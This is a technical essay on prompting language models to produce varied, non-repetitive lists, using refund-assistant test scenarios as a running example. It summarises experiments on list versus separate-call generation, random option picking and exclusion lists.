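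Models can stop listing answers too early. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark that asks models for sets of hypotheses, includes a problem with 40 valid answers. GPT-4o claimed systematic coverage after finding nine. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also stopped well short, saying that their lists were sufficient or that the possibilities were endless. All three concentrated on the simplest hypotheses and neglected the more complex ones, where most of the valid answers were. This is only one problem, and the models are no longer new, but the same habit would be a problem in a test suite. The model might list a late request and a missing receipt, then stop before reaching a gift bought partly with a voucher and returned by someone else.

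*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) explains that without an outline fixed in advance, a model has no principled way to tell whether a list is complete, so it both misses and repeats items, even with unlimited space. A coverage requirement supplies such an outline. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes writing out a complete set from judging whether a given candidate belongs to it, and describes silent omissions from the sets that models write themselves. A sentence such as "No further distinct scenarios exist" is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

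### A floor, a ceiling and a reason for stopping

A clause for the refund tests has to discourage both padding and stopping early. Nobody has tested the following wording as a whole, but the experiments support several of its parts:

"Write at least five and at most ten scenarios. Continue as long as you can find one that requires a different decision, or the same decision for a different reason. Do not split one case into two or repeat a case with new details. If you stop before ten, name the two best scenarios you rejected and give the number of the listed scenario that each one repeats."

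The floor is five because the team already knows of five items, one for each problem or entitlement named in its list of categories. Barali and Paudel found that a minimum doesn't lengthen lists when enough real items exist, so a floor of five should be safe. A floor of eight, chosen because eight sounds thorough, could create forced slots.

The ceiling should reflect how many scenarios the team can use. A high ceiling can become a target, as "up to k" did in many lists, and a low one cuts off real cases. If the team would run any number of useful tests, it can leave the ceiling out and say "If you stop" instead of "If you stop before ten".

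The model has to give a reason for stopping, with two rejected scenarios named, so that stopping early takes more work. Otherwise, it could satisfy the clause by writing five scenarios and adding that any others would be similar. The team can also check the rejected scenarios. If one of them is the gift bought with a voucher, the team can see that the list stopped too soon. The model can still get around this by rejecting two obvious duplicates, such as Maria with a different sweater, so it helps to add "Choose the rejected scenarios from different headings." In a JSON schema, the reason should have its own free-text field, and the list should have no minimum above five.

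When the number of items depends on the document, it's better not to set a minimum. A team reviewing an old conversation could write: "List every mistake the assistant made. There may be none. Quote the message that contains each mistake, and say if you are unsure about any part of the conversation." Requiring quotations won't prevent padding, because the model can also quote a harmless message accurately, but it lets a reader check each entry quickly.

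How strongly to word the permission depends on how the list will be used. If a tester will read it, the team can tolerate some padding and ask the model to keep looking, because the tester can delete an unnecessary scenario in a few seconds but may not notice a missing one until a real customer raises it. If a program will run every scenario and report the percentage passed, a shorter list is safer, because ten versions of Maria's sweater could make a poor assistant look reliable.

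When a list comes back short, the follow-up should do more than repeat the number. The team could ask about a particular gap: "Is there a distinct scenario in which the customer received the item as a gift? If so, add it. If not, leave the list unchanged and explain why." This asks the model to judge one case and allows it to add nothing.

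## One list, separate calls or one item at a time

A follow-up question about a missing scenario works only if the scenarios already written are still in the model's context. Whether they are depends on how the team generates the items, so a clause that works well with one method may have no effect with another.

### What each item depends on

There are three basic methods. Let $c$ be the request, including its distinctness clause, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the items.

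With independent sampling, the team sends the same request $n$ times, each time in a new conversation. The model draws every item from the same distribution:

$$y_k \sim p(\cdot \mid c).$$

With list prompting, the team asks for all the items in one reply. The model writes each item as a continuation of the ones before it:

$$y_k \sim p(\cdot \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

With iterative prompting, the team asks for one item, copies it into a new request, and asks for another:

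$$y_k \sim p\big(\cdot \mid c(y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\big),$$

where $c(y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$ is the request rewritten to include the items so far.

A model can follow "different from the others" in a list or an iterative request because it can see the other items. In separate calls it can't see them, so the phrase can at most push each call towards something less typical, as the "stand out" sentence did in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The calls may then all produce the same less typical item. A clause for separate calls has to specify what the model should produce in each one, for example by giving a category or a row of values from the table of axes.

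The refund scenarios show how often separate calls repeat themselves. Take the invented probabilities used earlier, with 0.80 for a routine approval, 0.12 for a late request and 0.08 for a refund to a different card. The expected number of kinds among $n$ separate calls is

$$\sum_j \big[1 - (1 - p_j)^n\big],$$

which is about 2.3 for ten calls. Eight of the ten scenarios will be routine approvals on average, and about one time in nine all ten will be. A list that obeyed a clause against repeating a kind would find all three kinds in three items.

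Software can reduce this repetition while keeping the calls separate. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, builds on arithmetic sampling. The software lays out the possible next words around a circle, giving each an arc proportional to its probability. To get three answers, it places three pointers 120 degrees apart and turns them together by a random amount, so they are less likely to land on the same word. Each answer on its own still follows the model's probabilities. Sato also arranges the vocabulary so that similar words are neighbours, because otherwise two pointers can land on "Christmas" and "christmas". On questions with several common answers, the spacing improved coverage of people's answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points, and the new arrangement added at most 0.33. The models were small, and the method requires control of the software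 that runs the model, so it can't be used in an ordinary chat window.

### Five solutions to one maths problem

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that each have one correct answer but often several ways to reach it. They used five versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and had a larger model reduce every solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. The diversity score is the percentage of distinct steps among all the steps in a set of solutions.

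| Model | Diversity of steps: separate | List | One at a time | Mean accuracy: separate | List | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 64.1 | 79.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.7 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.7 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

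Both methods that show the model its earlier solutions scored higher than separate calls every time, but the score is biased in favor of the lists because they were shorter. The list prompt asked for "multiple different solutions" without giving a number and got between 2.27 and 3.90 on average, while the other two methods aimed for five. If every solution in a set were the same, a set of two would score 50 and a set of five would score 20.

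A rough correction is to multiply the score by the number of solutions, which estimates how many completely different solutions would contain as many distinct steps. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 1.5 for separate calls, 1.8 for the list and 3.9 for one solution at a time. With this correction, the list's advantage over separate calls shrinks for every model, almost disappearing for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and reversing for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Asking for one solution at a time scores highest for all five models. Wrong solutions can inflate the corrected score too, because a mistaken step is usually new.

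Drift, in which later items move away from the task because the model has already used the obvious good answers, may explain part of Qwen3-14B's fall in accuracy from 0.94 to 0.73, but not all of it. The model writes its first solution before there are any others to avoid. If that solution were as accurate as one from a separate call, at least one solution in the set would be right for about 94% of problems, however bad the later ones were, but the actual figure was 83%. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to answers that their program failed to read, and the other four models lost at most 0.04 under iteration. Drift is therefore a plausible risk, but these results give little direct evidence of it.

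In the refund task, drift might produce a tenth scenario in which a customer asks how to clean an inherited kettle. This differs from the other nine, but the customer isn't asking for a refund. Repeating the full task in every request, along with the facts each scenario must contain, helps prevent this.

Jain and colleagues' results with defined requests don't show an overall winner either. Claude 4 Sonnet produced more varied creative writing one item at a time, but more varied advice in a list. Both gaps were small, and the wording of the two requests differed.

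### Finding the differences before writing the list

Putting the items in one reply may not help unless the model first considers how they could differ. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a passage, part of a conversation and an ambiguous question. One passage describes the history of Silesia, a region in central Europe, and the question is "What other state ruled it?", although several did. The ambiguous questions had 2.21 valid answers on average.

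| Method | Questions with every valid answer found | Answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 10.6% | 62.6% |
| Five separate calls | 17.9% | 62.0% |
| Ten separate calls | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| List of up to five, no reasoning first | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| List of up to five, reasoning about ambiguity first | 35.8% | 42.6% |

Doubling the separate calls from five to ten found almost nothing new. The list did well only when the model first worked out the possible readings of the question, and without that step it did worse than five separate calls. The comparison isn't quite fair to separate calls, since their prompt never mentioned ambiguity. More than half of the list's answers were wrong. On a second task, turning ambiguous requests into database queries, separate calls never found every valid query, and the list with reasoning did so for only 2.3% of requests.

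As an easy precaution, the refund team could add "First list the facts that could change the shop's decision" before its request for scenarios.

### Letting a random number choose

Even a model that can list many options tends to choose the same ones. Gacha Decoding, the method from Geng and colleagues mentioned earlier, therefore lets the model propose the options and a program choose among them. To produce one response, it works as follows:

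1. The model names the decisions that will shape the response, without making them. There are at most four for chat and stories, and six for image descriptions.
2. The model lists at least 24 distinct options for the first decision (32 for stories and images), and a program picks one at random with equal chances.
3. The model sees that choice and lists options for the next decision, and the program picks again. This continues until every decision has a value.
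4. The model lists eight overall approaches that fit all the choices, and the program picks one.
5. In a new conversation, the model writes the response from the request and the choices. If a choice conflicts with the request, the instructions give priority to the request.

If the successive lists hold $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_r$ options, the chance of any particular sequence of picks is

$$\frac{1}{m_1} \times \frac{1}{m_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{m_r}.$$

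Four lists of 24 and one of eight allow about 2.65 million sequences, although many will lead to similar responses.

Later lists depend on earlier choices, so they can contain options that would never appear on a general list. Suppose the first choice for a refund scenario is "refund already paid". When the model lists ways the customer might present the problem, it can suggest a closed bank account or a refund that went to a former partner's card, which make sense only once that first choice is fixed.

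Geng and colleagues removed each part of the method to test what it contributes. They generated 128 responses per prompt with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May 2026, and computed the Vendi score. They counted only responses whose quality was at least 95% of the average for ordinary separate calls on the same prompt.

| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
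| Model picks from its own options | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
| Model decides without listing options | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
| Model lists whole plans, program picks one | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |
| Options for each decision ignore earlier choices | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |

Scores fell most when the model picked from its own list of options. When told to choose at random, it chose options near the middle of the list more often, so a die or a spreadsheet works better than an instruction such as "choose one at random". The method in the last row, which resembles the earlier one of filling in a table of axes independently, scored about a quarter lower on chat but almost the same on images. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, scoring 8.24 on chat with the full method and 3.95 when it picked for itself.

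The method depends on the option lists, and a model can pad those too. The refund table has five reasons for a refund. If the instructions demand at least 24, the model must add 19 more, which might include "no longer wants it", "bought it on impulse" and other versions of a changed mind. If 20 of the 24 options mean the same thing, a fair draw will choose that meaning 83% of the time. For an axis with few real values, the team should not set a minimum number of options and should merge synonyms before drawing.

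### Why plain lists did so well

In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues compared the full method with several simpler ones. The table shows the Vendi scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 responses per prompt, again counting only those that passed the quality check. The persona method tells the model to answer each call as a different person, taken from a large collection of descriptions.

| Method | Chat | Stories | Images | Stories that passed |
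|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 11.84 | 10.03 | 97.8% |
| Plain lists | 7.87 | 5.65 | 6.78 | 19.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 6.91 | 3.58 | 46.8% |
| Personas | 5.54 | 8.37 | 4.63 | 83.8% |
| Separate calls | 1.84 | 5.53 | 2.98 | 79.5% |

In the plain list prompt, Geng and colleagues asked for "meaningfully distinct" responses that covered the full range of good possibilities. On chat and images, this prompt beat everything except the full method. Within a list, the model has its earlier responses in context and can avoid repeating them. Geng and colleagues also suggest that lists looked better here than in earlier studies because they tuned the number of responses per list carefully and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, compared with about 8 to 32 in earlier work.

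Stories were different. Before the quality check, lists scored higher for variety than separate calls, 9.67 to 5.62. But their average quality was 11.8 out of 20, compared with 15.2 for separate calls, and fewer than one in five of their stories passed. The model had to write eight stories in a single reply, and Geng and colleagues argue that it can't reason about so much long text at once. These are averages over whole lists, so they don't show whether the eighth story was worse than the first. In practice, a common problem is that entries get thinner as the list goes on. The first refund scenario might include an order history and a misleading message, while the tenth reads "A customer wants money back for a hat." The tenth takes very little work to write, but it's new, so it satisfies a clause that asks only for distinct scenarios. The minimum content for every item, discussed under category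 coverage, therefore matters most at the end of a list.

Separate lists also repeat one another, because the model can avoid only what is in the current list. Geng and colleagues showed this by always taking the most probable next token, which removes the randomness from the model's writing. With ordinary randomness, plain lists from Qwen3.5-27B were almost as varied as the full method, Gacha Decoding, with chat scores of 11.01 and 11.29. Without it, the score for lists fell to 5.29, because every call tended to return the same list, while the score for Gacha Decoding fell only to 10.62.

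Verbalized Sampling asks for several responses in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method in the paper of the same name, reported 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing. Geng and colleagues, using a different measure, also found it better than separate calls on stories, by a factor of about 1.25 for Claude and 1.55 for GPT-5.5. But their results conflict with the original claim that it improves on plain lists. It scored little more than half as much as plain lists on Claude's chat responses and did better than them only on stories.

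The wording of the two prompts may explain much of this. The version of Verbalized Sampling that Geng and colleagues used tells the model to sample responses at random from the full distribution. Unlike the list prompt, it doesn't ask for the responses to differ, so a model that followed it exactly would return the typical answer again and again. On stories, Verbalized Sampling had a different advantage, a target length of about 400 words, which Geng and colleagues added because the model otherwise wrote single sentences. The program discarded the estimated probabilities after the reply came back. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found Verbalized Sampling similar to or worse than a plain request for as many valid answers as possible.

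### What the gain costs

Geng and colleagues report that about 55 responses from Gacha Decoding matched the chat diversity of 256 responses from lists. They describe this as 4.7 times fewer, counting finished responses rather than calls. With four decisions, each Gacha Decoding response takes seven calls: one to plan, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. So 55 responses take 385 calls. The lists held 32 responses each, so 256 responses took eight calls.

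More of the responses also failed the quality check, with 20.5% failing on chat with Claude compared with 5.2% for separate calls. But the method can produce kinds of responses that the others miss. When the task was a horror story set in a Singapore apartment building, it produced several stories addressed to "you", while none of the other methods did so in 256 attempts. Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, it also improved as the model got better at following instructions, whereas separate calls tended to become less varied on chat and images.

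Extra calls can also go to different models. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models on requests from real users, scoring the number and quality of distinct answers among 50. The best single model scored 23.8%. Splitting the answers between the best two raised this only to 25.6%, while choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have given 33.0%. On a second set of questions, splitting the answers lowered the score slightly.

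### How long a list should be

Even very short lists remove some of the bias of separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple random choices, such as picking a number from 1 to 5 with equal chances. The error is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the model's choices match the requested chances and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The error was 0.60 with one number per call, 0.24 with two and 0.00 with five. For an unequal distribution over five options, it was still 0.20 with five items per list and fell to 0.01 with ten. The model can match the requested proportions across several items in a list, which it can't do with a single item.

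Results don't keep improving as lists get longer. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) asked models for random numbers in lists of 10 or 35. For several models, lists of around 10 worked best, and lists of 35 lost part of the gain. OLMo-3 7B benefited from both lengths, while the very small Llama 3.2 1B did worse with lists and dropped sharply at 35, probably because it repeated itself.

These experiments measure how well a model imitates chance, which is only loosely related to writing varied scenarios. Geng and colleagues' results are more relevant. They tried lists of 8 to 256 responses on several open-weight models and settled on 32 for chat and image descriptions and 8 for stories. Eight was the shortest length they tried, so a shorter list might suit stories better. Liu and colleagues compared asking for one, two or all answers at a time, and got the most diverse sets by asking for all of them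 in one prompt.

### Counting calls and tokens

The following count is for ten refund scenarios. It assumes 300 tokens for the request, 150 tokens per scenario, and 240 tokens per plan or list of options. It leaves out short extra instructions and any hidden reasoning.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Separate calls | 10 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
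| One at a time | 10 | 9,750 | 1,500 |
| Options listed once, program picks, separate calls | 11 | 3,300 | 1,740 |
| Gacha Decoding, four decisions | 70 | 45,000 | 15,900 |

Iterative prompting reads more because each request contains all the earlier items. With a request of $P$ tokens and items of $L$ tokens, the total is

$$nP + L\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of $n$. For 100 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the model would read nearly 5 million tokens. Showing it a 20-token summary of each earlier conversation reduces this to 129,000. Reasoning before the answer can change the comparison further, because the model reasons only once for a list but repeats its reasoning for every call with the other methods. Separate calls have the shortest wait, since they can all run at once.

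For about ten short items, one list is the best place to start because it is the cheapest method and the model can compare the items as it writes. For very short items, such as product names, a list of around 30 is reasonable. Beyond that, several lists work better, with different categories assigned to each so that they don't all begin with the same item.

When items are long, choosing them should be a separate step from writing them. If each refund test is a full conversation of 1,000 words, the team can ask for ten one-line plans in one list, check them, and then send each plan to its own call. The plans are short enough to compare, and the model has only one conversation to write per call. If the team knows the axes along which the tests should vary, a program can choose the plans instead.

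Asking for one item at a time works well for small sets that someone reads as they grow. A tester who sees three refusals in a row can ask for a case where the shop should pay, and can remove a bad scenario before the model builds on it. The full version of Gacha Decoding is worth the extra effort mainly when the team needs hundreds of varied responses and can't list the important differences itself. The refund team can list most of them, so for 100 short scenarios it would do better to draw 100 rows from its table and have the model write them up in ten lists of ten.

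## Excluding what has already been given

Separate lists repeat one another because the model can't see the earlier ones. With an exclusion list, the team puts earlier or unwanted items in the prompt and tells the model not to repeat them. The refund team could list the scenarios from previous replies, the tests it already runs, and the routine approval it has seen too often. The method suits iterative prompting, but it also works between batches.

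The basic procedure is short:

1. After each reply, delete the duplicates and record every remaining item as a short entry.
2. Put the entries in the next request, along with a rule for what counts as a repeat.
3. When several entries share an idea, replace them with one.
4. Stop when further requests no longer produce anything useful.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first two steps.

### What to record

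An entry can contain an item's full text, its title or the idea behind it. The choice determines what the model can write next without breaking the ban:

| Recorded | Entry for the first refund scenario | What the entry still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | "Maria bought a sweater for $40 five days ago..." | The same story about James and a kettle |
| Title | "Maria's unused sweater" | "James's unused kettle" |
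| Idea | "Refund due: bought within 30 days, unused, order number available" | A different decision, or a different reason for it |

For the refund tests, the third form is best because it describes the scenario in the same terms as the team's definition of a difference. It is also much shorter than the full text. Full text makes sense when the wording itself must not be repeated, as with advertising slogans.

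The model can draft the entries if the team asks for one line per scenario that gives the decision and the fact behind it. Someone should check those lines, because a wrong entry excludes the wrong thing. For example, if a scenario contains both a late request and a missing receipt but the entry mentions only the receipt, the model may avoid missing receipts and keep writing about late requests.

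### A clause that forbids repeating earlier replies

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested an exclusion clause as one of their comparison methods in *One Model, Many Modes*. They kept the whole conversation in context and repeatedly asked the model for one more response "substantively different from every response already given". The clause required a different "idea, content, approach, or perspective" and specified that "superficial rewording is not sufficient". It also required the model to keep the original topic, format and other constraints, which should limit drift from the task.

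Three small open-weight models each wrote ten responses per prompt. The prompts came from four collections and ranged from open-ended questions to poems and maths problems. Gemini 3 Flash then rated quality and diversity from 1 to 5. The table shows each model's average over the four collections.

| Model | Quality, separate calls | Quality, with the clause | Diversity, separate calls | Diversity, with the clause |
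|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.82 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.39 | 2.54 | 2.08 | 2.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.94 | 3.19 | 2.03 | 3.95 |

Llama's responses became far more varied, while Qwen's didn't change much overall. Quality fell in all 12 combinations of model and collection, and diversity fell in three. Two of the three involved the tiny Qwen model, perhaps because a model of that size imitates the replies it is shown regardless of the instruction.

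The study's own method, SEPO, varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, and never shows the model its earlier responses. A language model proposes many system prompts, and a program selects ten, one at a time. From the prompts that pass a quality check, it picks the one whose outputs differ most from those of the nearest prompt already chosen. The model's default prompt counts as already chosen, so the search moves away from the usual answers without any wording that forbids them. For each response, the program picks one of the ten prompts at random.

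Averaged over all 12 combinations, SEPO scored 3.30 for quality and 3.43 for diversity, while the exclusion clause scored 3.00 and 2.81. Even ten system prompts that a model wrote without any search scored higher than the clause on both measures, at 3.50 and 2.95. On Llama, however, the clause produced more diversity than either alternative, though with lower quality.

The diversity scores are the least reliable part of this comparison. When Chen and colleagues had five models rate the same SEPO outputs, the ratings agreed less on diversity than on quality or novelty, and Gemini's were the highest. No people rated the responses. The models that produced the responses were also small, and larger ones may handle such a clause better. The larger models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did benefit from seeing earlier outputs, though planning directions in advance gave more variety per token.

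### The most obvious answer is the hardest to exclude

A ban is most needed when it forbids what the model would otherwise write. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested such bans with 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer in one word. Rana first measured the probability that the model would give the expected word, then added the instruction "Do not use the word" followed by that word, and drew 16 answers to each prompt.

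| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that contained it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 44% |

If $P_0$ is the probability without the ban, the fitted curve is

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76P_0}}.$$

The curve gives 5% at $P_0 = 0$, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Individual prompts varied widely around it, so it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular ban will work. The ban had a large effect on strongly expected words, which would have appeared at least 80% of the time without it, but these words still got through most often.

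Rana found some support for the popular explanation that naming a word primes the model to use it. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed, compared with 13% of those where it worked. In the other failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. For strongly expected words, the ban reduced the probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked and 0.19 when it failed. Part of that gap follows from Rana's definition of a failure as a prompt where the forbidden word appeared in the model's most likely answer.

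The model calculates in 28 successive stages, called layers, and Rana traced the difference to the last six. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part can raise or lower a word's score. In the final layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score, and attention lowered it by a much smaller amount. When the ban failed, the feed-forward network raised the score more and attention lowered it less.

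To test whether these layers carry the ban's effect, Rana replaced the model's internal state in one layer at a time with the state from a run without the ban. This changed nothing in the early layers, but in the last layer it raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.38 where the ban had worked. Where the ban had failed, replacing the late states lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely in some of those cases. The model's attention to the forbidden word did not predict failure, although it looks like an obvious sign of priming. It was greater than the attention to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

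### How much of this applies to ideas

The 44% figure shouldn't be applied to scenarios or other longer items. Rana chose prompts with a single best answer, so a model that obeyed the ban had to give a worse or wrong answer. A request for refund scenarios has many good answers, so the model can leave out Maria's sweater without giving a worse one. The experiment also covers only one model, a fairly small one.

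The dependence on probability may well carry over. A model that would write a routine approval 80% of the time will probably return to one more often than to a rare case, so the entry for the routine approval needs the clearest wording and the closest check. An idea is also harder to exclude than a word in one respect, because it can be expressed in thousands of different sentences. Rana's program could detect "Paris" in any answer, but no simple search will find every scenario in which a refund is plainly due.

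Rana suggests banning a category or stating what the answer should contain, instead of naming the forbidden word. For example, "use only general geographic terms" could replace a ban on "Paris". Rana did not test these alternatives and expects them to help only with priming. Still, the positive version is easy to try. The refund team could replace "Do not write about recent purchases in unused condition" with "In every new scenario, the shop must have a reason to refuse the refund or to check something first."

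### Removing the usual phrases leaves the usual ideas

A team can find the obvious answers before it starts. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, sent each prompt to a model 12 times and looked for what the answers had in common. For creative writing, their program collected phrases of two to four words found in at least two answers, removed generic phrases and those taken from the prompt, and kept up to 12 of the rest. In science fiction, "AI uprising" was a typical example.

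Their system then wrote a new answer while lowering the score of every word in those phrases. This happens inside the software that runs the model, so it is a stricter ban than an instruction in a prompt. In a test with 1,200 outputs, the penalty removed an average of 0.38 listed phrases per output. But it increased the embedding distance from the usual answers by only 0.012, and the distance among the new answers by only 0.002, which suggests that the ideas stayed the same.

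A second component changed the meaning much more. It subtracts a smaller model's scores from a larger model's, so that continuations both models favour become less likely. This increased the distance from the usual answers by 0.43, but on its own it produced gibberish, so it needed further controls.

The refund team can do the first half of the method in an ordinary chat window by sending its request in a dozen new conversations and noting which scenarios recur. The entries in the exclusion list should describe those scenarios by decision and reason. If the list only excluded phrases such as "has not worn it" and "asks for her money back", the model could write the same routine approval in different words.

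### Obeying the ban and still answering well

Avoiding everything on the list can make a model's answer worse. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open-weight models. They told the models not to use the listed words or "any word with the same root".

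| Share of descriptions that kept to the rules | No ban | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% |

Short lists of forbidden words worked fairly well, especially when the model could reason first. These bans were easier to follow than Rana's, because a player can describe a carpenter in many ways without saying "wood". An optional reasoning mode seems worth turning on for requests with exclusions.

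The models also had to describe each word well enough for people to guess it. People guessed the right word from 23% of the descriptions written with the ban in the prompt, and from 38% of those written while software blocked the forbidden words instead. Candussio and colleagues think that the instruction made the models overcautious and their descriptions vague, while the software forced them to look for precise alternatives. The evidence is thin, because only eight people took part and the results were pooled across models. Software blocking also caused strange failures, such as Gemma describing semolina as a small drop of liquid, like a tear.

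An exclusion list could likewise push the model towards refund scenarios that are too vague to repeat any on the list. Specifying the minimum that every item must contain also guards against this.

### Forbidding a method

Some exclusions apply to how an item works instead of what it contains. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, a study of code generation by Lu and colleagues, introduced denial prompting, which forbids a technique that an earlier solution used. If the first program solves a problem with a loop, for example, the next request can rule out loops. Renaming the variables doesn't satisfy that instruction, and software can often detect a violation.

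Chen and colleagues' comparison of methods lists denial prompting as fully addressing diversity but only partly addressing quality and novelty. They judged the method from its design and did not run it.

For refund tests, the equivalent of a technique is whatever makes the scenario difficult. After a scenario where the customer has missed the return deadline, the team could write "Do not use the return deadline to make the next scenario difficult." The model then has to find another source of difficulty, such as a refund the shop has already paid.

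This kind of ban uses up possibilities quickly. A school maths problem may have only two or three sensible methods, so if every round forbids another one, the model can soon produce only a poor solution or a disguised version of an old one. The bans should also expire when the team moves on to a new task. A deadline that made one scenario difficult may still be useful in another about a parcel that spent three weeks in the post.

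### What a long list costs

As with iterative prompting, the model rereads everything listed so far in each request. With 100 rounds, one new item per round and 30 tokens per entry, it rereads a total of

$$30 \times \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 148{,}500 \text{ tokens}.$$

Recording the full text of each scenario, at 150 tokens each, would raise this to 742,500 tokens. The last request alone would contain nearly 15,000 tokens of old scenarios, compared with perhaps 300 for the task description.

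Batches reduce the total more than shorter entries do. If each request asks for $b$ items, and $n$ items of $L$ tokens are needed in all, the model rereads

$$\frac{Ln}{2}\left(\frac{n}{b} - 1\right)$$

tokens. Ten batches of ten scenarios therefore require only 13,500 tokens of rereading. Alternatively, the team can divide the 100 scenarios among five categories and show only the entries from the category it is working on. With one scenario per request, that comes to 28,500 tokens. It works only if the categories don't overlap, because the model can't see a near-duplicate under another heading.

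Making a list easier for a person to read and keep accurate is a better reason to shorten it than saving tokens, which may be cheap enough to ignore at this scale. If twelve entries describe customers who missed the deadline by different numbers of days, one entry can replace them with little loss: "Refund refused because the deadline has passed, whatever the number of days." Two entries are worth merging whenever they would rule out the same new scenario.

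Merging entries can exclude too much. "Anything about deadlines" is shorter still, but it also excludes the customer who sent the parcel on day 29 and the one whose replacement arrived after the deadline. Before replacing several entries with a broader one, the team should try to think of a useful scenario it would forbid. If one comes to mind easily, the broader entry needs an exception or narrower wording.

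### Three ways round a list

Renaming, as with James's kettle, is the simplest. Entries that record the idea prevent most renaming, and the clause can add that a new name, product, price or phrase doesn't make a scenario new.

The second way is to choose something not on the list that is almost the same as an item on it. A model that may not repeat a request made 31 days after delivery can write about one made after 32 days. If the list includes a refund to a different card, the next customer may ask for the money in a different bank account. Similarly, in the Taboo experiment, when the prompt banned certain words and their relatives, 2.6% of Gemma's descriptions contained one of the words and another 4.6% contained only a relative.

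Some similar scenarios are worth keeping, such as two requests on either side of the deadline. A ban on "similar" scenarios would remove one of them, so the clause should say how to tell whether two scenarios are distinct. This team compares the shop's decision and the reason for it.

The third way is possible only when the ban is too broad. Suppose the team wants to avoid repeats and writes "No dates, payment cards, missing receipts, damaged goods or delivery problems." The model can comply by inventing a customer who wants a refund because an astrologer advised against owning a kettle. The scenario is new, but without a date nobody can tell whether the shop owes a refund.

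Automatic bans can block more than intended. One Taboo card forbade the Italian phrase "per la miseria", and one version of the blocking software banned each of its words separately. Because many longer words begin with "per" or "la", the software blocked 2,171 pieces of vocabulary, including the start of the Italian word for "width". A second version avoided this by checking each word only after the model had finished it. The refund team would make the same mistake if it banned keywords from its old scenarios, such as "order", "card" and "return".

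Khan and Wester pushed their system toward more unusual answers by raising the strength of its subtraction step from 0 to 2.4. The distance from the usual answers rose from 0.18 to 0.37, with almost all of the gain coming by a strength of 1.8, while similarity to the prompt fell throughout, from 0.56 to 0.46. At a moderate strength, the results were still readable, and the 16 people in the user study rated them more coherent than ordinary outputs, at 3.92 compared with 3.48 out of 5. An exclusion list has no strength setting, but each broad entry has a comparable effect, and the team can remove it if the next scenarios get worse.

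### Wording the ban and knowing when to stop

For the refund tests, a request for the next batch could read:

"We already have the cases listed below. Write up to five new refund requests. Each must require a decision or a reason for a decision that is not on the list. New names, products, prices or wording do not make a case new. Each customer must still be asking this shop for a refund, and each scenario must include the order history and the customer's opening message. If the only cases left are ones a shop would never meet, write fewer and say so."

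The entries follow, each with a decision and a reason. Nobody has tested this exact wording. The sentence about what every scenario must contain serves the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' instruction to preserve the original constraints. "Up to five" matters more with every round, because each entry reduces the number of cases left, and a fixed number would eventually require more scenarios than there are cases.

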